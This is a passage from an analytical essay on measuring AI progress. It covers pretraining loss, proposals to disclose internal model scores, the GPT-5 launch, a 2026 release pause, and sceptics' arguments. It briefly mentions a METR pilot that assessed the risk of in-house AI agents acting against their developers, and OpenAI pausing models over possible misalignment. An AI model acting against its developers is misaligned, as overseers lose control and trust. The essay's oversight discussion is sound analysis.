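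Pretraining loss is useful here because RL doesn't affect it. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which late RL can't explain, though better data or larger training runs could. Anthropic's own trend over the next year should also help distinguish between the explanations. After a single gain from RL, the slope would stay the same or fall back. If AI is driving the research, the slope should keep rising, because each stronger model should help build the next one sooner.

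On present evidence, a late gain from RL probably explains a good part of how Anthropic's acceleration began. It explains the pace in October 2026 less well, because by then researchers were using far better agents for much more of their work. But estimates of how much AI contributed to the acceleration depend almost entirely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### How outsiders could see more

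The simplest remedy would be for companies to publish the scores of unreleased models after a delay, along with the dates on which employees began to use them. METR did this in its chart for a few of Anthropic's models, without their real names. Anthropic allowed those scores to be published but removed details of its methods, so it evidently considered the scores less sensitive. A fixed delay would not distort the pace that outsiders measure, but a company that could choose when to publish might pick times that suited it. No rule requires companies to publish such scores.

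Regular independent assessments would reveal more about causes, because evaluators can question researchers and see internal data. Such assessments have begun, but companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR said that, apart from the redactions it points out, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The pilot dealt with safety rather than the speed of research, so the companies may have had less to hide from one another.

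The main obstacle to assessments with inside access is that the company decides what evaluators may ask for and what they may publish. An agreement that fixed both in advance, with an independent referee to settle disputed redactions, would remove some of that control and make it harder for a company to drop a check halfway through. Staff time is a smaller obstacle. An assessment the size of the one at Anthropic takes about 28 weeks of one person's work, so assessing four companies twice a year would need about five full-time people. They would cost very little compared with what the companies spend on computing.

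If every developer reported its pretraining loss, outsiders could see whether the companies' base models were all improving faster at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss records, but they did so voluntarily and measured loss on different private texts. A common standard would require a test text that nobody could train on, perhaps held by an evaluator who runs each company's models on it. Even then, loss wouldn't measure the effects of RL, so it would provide only an indirect test of nostalgebraist's explanation.

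Companies can't opt out of legal duties, and one that covers internal models is already in force. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, the largest developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law exempts these summaries from public records requests, and it doesn't require benchmark scores or the date on which a model came into use. The state may therefore learn that a company considers its internal model safe without learning how capable it is. The European Union's AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to placing a model on the European market, so it is doubtful how far they apply to a model used only inside the company that developed it.

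A short list of facts would be more useful for measuring the pace of progress than a long risk assessment. The law could require each developer to report when employees began using a new model, how it scored on an agreed set of tests and how much computing power each stage of its training used. A regulator could then publish the figures six months later. Companies would object most to reporting the computing figures, because these would help competitors, but outsiders need them most to find out why progress has sped up.

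## The argument that AI has stalled

Most people never look at an index or a loss curve. They judge the pace of AI by the models they use, and when a new one disappoints them, some conclude that AI has stalled. Their reasoning usually has three premises:

1. The models people use have improved little lately.
2. Those models are close to the best that exist.
3. The improvement users notice keeps pace with the improvement in capability.

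If all three are true, progress at the frontier has probably slowed. But developers have sometimes been months ahead of what they sell, so the models people use may be well behind the best ones. Two episodes, in August 2025 and August 2026, help test the claim that the models in use had stopped improving.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after repeated delays, and the launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* mentions misleading performance graphs and usage limits. OpenAI also removed its older models without warning, then restored them after users protested.

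Many commentators saw a deeper problem. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects some of the headlines, including *New Scientist*'s that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown and the *Financial Times*'s asking whether AI was hitting a wall. Advisor Perspectives' *Is AI Winter Upon Us?* (2025) asked whether tangible progress had stopped, even if investment had not. Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

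Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* treated the return of the old models as a sign of a technical plateau, but people can want a model back because they like its manner. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had retired. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, they mourned its voice and its influence on their lives.

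How big a step GPT-5 was depends on which model a person had used before. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI.

| Earlier OpenAI model | Released | ECI score | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 127 | 23 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 13 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 3 |

A user who moved from o3 to GPT-5 gained about three points. The frontier's trend would have given about four over the sixteen weeks between the two releases, a difference within the margin of error. A user who went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gained nearly eight times as much as the o3 user. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Zvi quotes in *GPT-5*, argued that the real leap came between April 2024 and April 2025 and was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names before it released GPT-5.

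When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* reporter which benchmarks showed a slowdown, one of the two examples was HumanEval, a programming test. GPT-3 solved none of its problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5 therefore cut GPT-4's failure rate by four fifths. Its 26-point gain could not have matched GPT-4's 67-point gain, because only 33 points remained.

METR's time horizon has no such maximum. It was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It grew 33-fold in the 34 months between the first two models and 27-fold in the 29 months between the last two, which means it doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and every 6.1 in the second. That isn't a stall, but I would not call it an acceleration either, because part of the second increase was in the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

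GPT-5 lagged on some tests. It scored 9.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%. Little more than a year later, the best score was 96%. The best ECI score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, slightly more than expected from the trend.

Pessimists who suspected in August 2025 that OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining were right about that. OpenAI's loss record, published 15 months later, shows that apart from GPT-4.5 its base models had barely improved since GPT-4. But reinforcement learning was making up for it, and other companies did not depend on OpenAI's base models. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that GPT-5 could be a small step up from GPT-4 without AI progress having stalled.

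### The pause of August 2026

A year later, the public frontier did stop moving for a while. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that AI seemed to be "sort of paused", at least at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI had said it was pausing development of some models while it dealt with possible misalignment. Siegler didn't claim that research had run out of ideas, but did list less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of computing power, a wish to cut spending before going public, and an attempt to shut out competitors.

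The ECI fitted this impression, as Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 71 days, since 9 June. But the 13 reasoning models on Epoch AI's trend line had arrived 53 days apart on average. If records came at random at that rate, about one gap in four would last longer than 71 days. *Open Models Approach the Frontier, Push Prices Further Toward Zero* (Linford, 2026) reported that open-weight models were also catching up on some coding and agent benchmarks. This is little evidence about the pace of research at the leading companies, because followers always gain ground while the leaders release nothing better.

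People were still getting better results from existing models. *Nvidia Puts Frontier AI in Open Hands* (Linford, 2026) describes a demonstration by the chip company Nvidia, which TechCrunch reported on 21 August. Nvidia put new software around Claude Opus 5 without changing the model itself, and the score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, rose from 30% to 100%. Nvidia's engineers could see those tasks in advance, though, so the perfect score may not carry over to tasks they hadn't seen.

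The pause in releases ended in the first three days of September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released updates on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Altman told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from their summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Judged by releases alone, progress would have suggested stagnation on 31 August and a breakthrough by the end of that week.

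OpenAI had Astra by August 7, when it began restricting where the model could run. The released version later scored 169 on the ECI, against 162.5 for the best model on sale in August. If the August version was about as good as the released one, the best model available to outsiders was between five and six months behind it at the usual rate of progress.

Some of the pause was real, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both deliberately stopped some of their training for a while. The autumn's scores were still above the trend, but without the pauses they might have been even higher, or the same models might have come out sooner.

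### Would users notice?

Many users could not tell whether models were still improving, though the argument also assumes they would notice. Suppose someone uses AI for recipes, emails and travel plans, and the hardest question they have ever asked it is how to divide an inheritance fairly. The best model in December 2024 answered that question well, and so have later models. This person's experience over the past two years would have been much the same whether models had improved enormously or not at all, so their impression that nothing has changed is almost no evidence about the frontier.

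The S-curve behind the ECI shows how uneven the effect can be. At the frontier's recent pace, capability rises by about 1.17 of the index's original units in two years. Suppose the curve has a slope of 1 and two people each ask 20 questions a week. One person's questions are four units easier than the model's starting level, and the other's are one unit harder.

| | Right at the start | Right after two years | What the user sees |
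|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday user | 98.2% | 99.4% | A wrong answer every nine weeks instead of every three |
| Specialist | 27% | 54% | About 11 right answers a week instead of 5 |

Both people used the same models, but the specialist would call the improvement dramatic and the everyday user might easily miss it. This is roughly what has happened with mathematics and programming since reasoning models arrived. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%, a gain that matters far more to a programmer than to someone planning a holiday.

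Frequent releases make a large overall improvement harder to see. Arena's top model in March 2026 would win about 74% of votes against the top model of early 2023. If its rating lead had built up in twelve equal steps, each new model would have won only 52% of votes against the one before it. A user would need about 2,000 side-by-side comparisons to tell that from an even split.

Arena is also the closest thing to a large blind test of whether users notice improvement, because it hides the models' names until people have voted. Its voters do notice improvement over three years. But they see two answers side by side, which ordinary users almost never do, and they choose to spend time testing chatbots.

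Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers an estimated $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The value to the median user tripled over that year, which included the GPT-5 launch. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary users were getting nothing new. But better models may not be the cause, since people also learn what to use AI for and companies add features such as web search.

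Users can also start making harder requests. Many programmers who once asked for a corrected function now ask for a whole feature, so their experience again reflects progress at the frontier, after a delay. Complaints from people who keep making harder requests are therefore better evidence of a stall than complaints from people whose requests have stayed the same.

### AI100 and the limits of scaling

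Some sceptical arguments are better than disappointment with a product. Every five years, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel that wrote the third report, published on 10 November 2026.

*Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the study panel's case that scaling, the use of ever more computing and data, is reaching its limits. The panel credits scaling with most of the last five years' progress, but argues that developers are running out of fresh, good data and that training the strongest models has become too expensive. It thinks future gains will come more from cleverer algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

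The long-run part of this argument is strong, since training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. The shift to reasoning has also already happened, and the ECI rose faster after it.

The claim that scaling is already running out now looks much weaker, at least for pretraining. Twelve days after the panel's report, OpenAI published figures showing that its models' loss had fallen faster in 2026 than ever before. Better methods may explain part of this, but a hard shortage of data should have made such a fall difficult. Patel and Han's small experiments also suggest that developers can still gain a lot by choosing better data.

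AI100 does not conclude that AI has stalled. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 takeaways, the last of which describes the pace of the past five years as unprecedented. The panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Progress can continue by other means even when one method is approaching its limits.

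The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because it sees no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Quartz cites an estimate of 0.01 percentage points for AI's contribution to American productivity growth. The panel's claim is about AI's useful effects, and it is still defensible for the economy as a whole. But it would also be true if a model were very capable and few companies had learned to use it.

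### Narayanan and Kapoor on insiders and adoption

In December 2024, after the press reports that scaling had hit a wall, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor published an essay called *Is AI progress slowing down?* They wrote that it was premature to declare scaling over, but their main criticism was of industry leaders, who had promised for years that scaling would continue and then changed their story within weeks. They argued that forecasts from insiders deserve little extra weight.

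They give three reasons not to defer to insiders' forecasts. First, so many companies are close to the state of the art that inside information puts insiders "at most a few months" ahead, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Second, technical expertise helps less than people think, because crude extrapolation of trends requires little of it and business and social factors matter at least as much. Third, insiders have a financial interest in what they say. Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling while OpenAI was raising money, then spoke of its limits after founding a start-up with far less capital.

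I think most of this argument still holds for forecasts. The public did wait a few months, about 15 weeks, for most of the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own staff overestimated the model in its first weeks.

But the argument doesn't apply to whether AI has stalled right now. Although a few months hardly matter to a forecast for 2029, they were the whole dispute in August 2026, when OpenAI's staff had access to Astra and everyone else could see only a flat chart. An insider's claim about the present is also easier to check than a forecast, since the model usually comes out within months.

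Narayanan and colleagues' predictions about reasoning models have held up unevenly. They correctly expected rapid short-term gains, mostly on tasks where answers are clearly right or wrong. They also noted that reasoning models did badly as agents. In their own test of reproducing the results of research papers, an agent using o1-mini scored 24%, while one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older kind of model, scored 38%. They thought, correctly, that this could be fixed fairly easily and that fixing it might make much stronger agents possible. They were more doubtful that spending millions of tokens on a real problem would ever help, but coding agents now routinely spend that many.

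One of their findings helps explain why progress has been so uneven. When a model keeps generating solutions until a checker accepts one, even slight faults in the checker can make results start to get worse after about ten attempts, because more and more of the accepted answers are wrong. A formal proof checker has almost no such faults, so developers can let a model try a mathematical problem thousands of times, but no one has a checker that reliable for a business plan.

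Their other main claim is that adoption limits AI's effects more than capability does. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss one reason. A system that books travel or drives a car has to make mistakes in the real world to learn from them, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. This part of the argument has held up best in 2026. Executives who used AI for an hour and a half a week did not need models with higher ECI scores to use it more.

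It fits research inside AI companies less well, because the developer is also the user and can adopt a model as soon as it works. Narayanan (2026) allows for something like this in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which defends the view of AI as "normal technology" unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) changes matters. METR's findings at Anthropic are the evidence most likely to reveal such a discontinuity, though they don't establish one.

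*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" isn't meant to mean slow or unimportant. A month after the GPT-5 launch, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had come to agree with them because the model disappointed might have misunderstood the thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than capability does. So Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics, don't accept that a disappointing model shows the frontier has stalled.

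### From a striking demonstration to general acceleration

The opposite inference has the same weaknesses. An AI does something astonishing that earlier models couldn't, people take it as a sign of general capability, and they conclude that progress is speeding up everywhere.

GPT-4 had this effect in March 2023. Within weeks, Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier research. Yet the best ECI score rose by only 0.3 points over the next eleven months. GPT-5 disappointed the public, but steady progress followed. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a good reason not to judge the pace of AI progress by the public's mood.

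Nvidia's perfect score shows that a demonstration may not involve a better model. A demonstration may also be weak evidence of other skills. ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026) notes that an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that such systems read an analogue clock correctly only about half the time.

The latest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the proof, together with a report on AI speeding up AI research, alarmed many people in the industry. They had good reason to be impressed, because the proof shows that AI has a new ability and so rules out the claim that its level in mathematics has stopped rising. A disappointing release can't establish that AI has stalled, since unreleased models may be able to do more.

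Like any single solved problem, it is much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. Inferring a general acceleration would require evidence from work that no computer can check, and there is still little of it. The best sign of a broad speed-up this autumn is Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score, which is about five months ahead of the trend, but that is a single result on an index that relies heavily on mathematics and programming.
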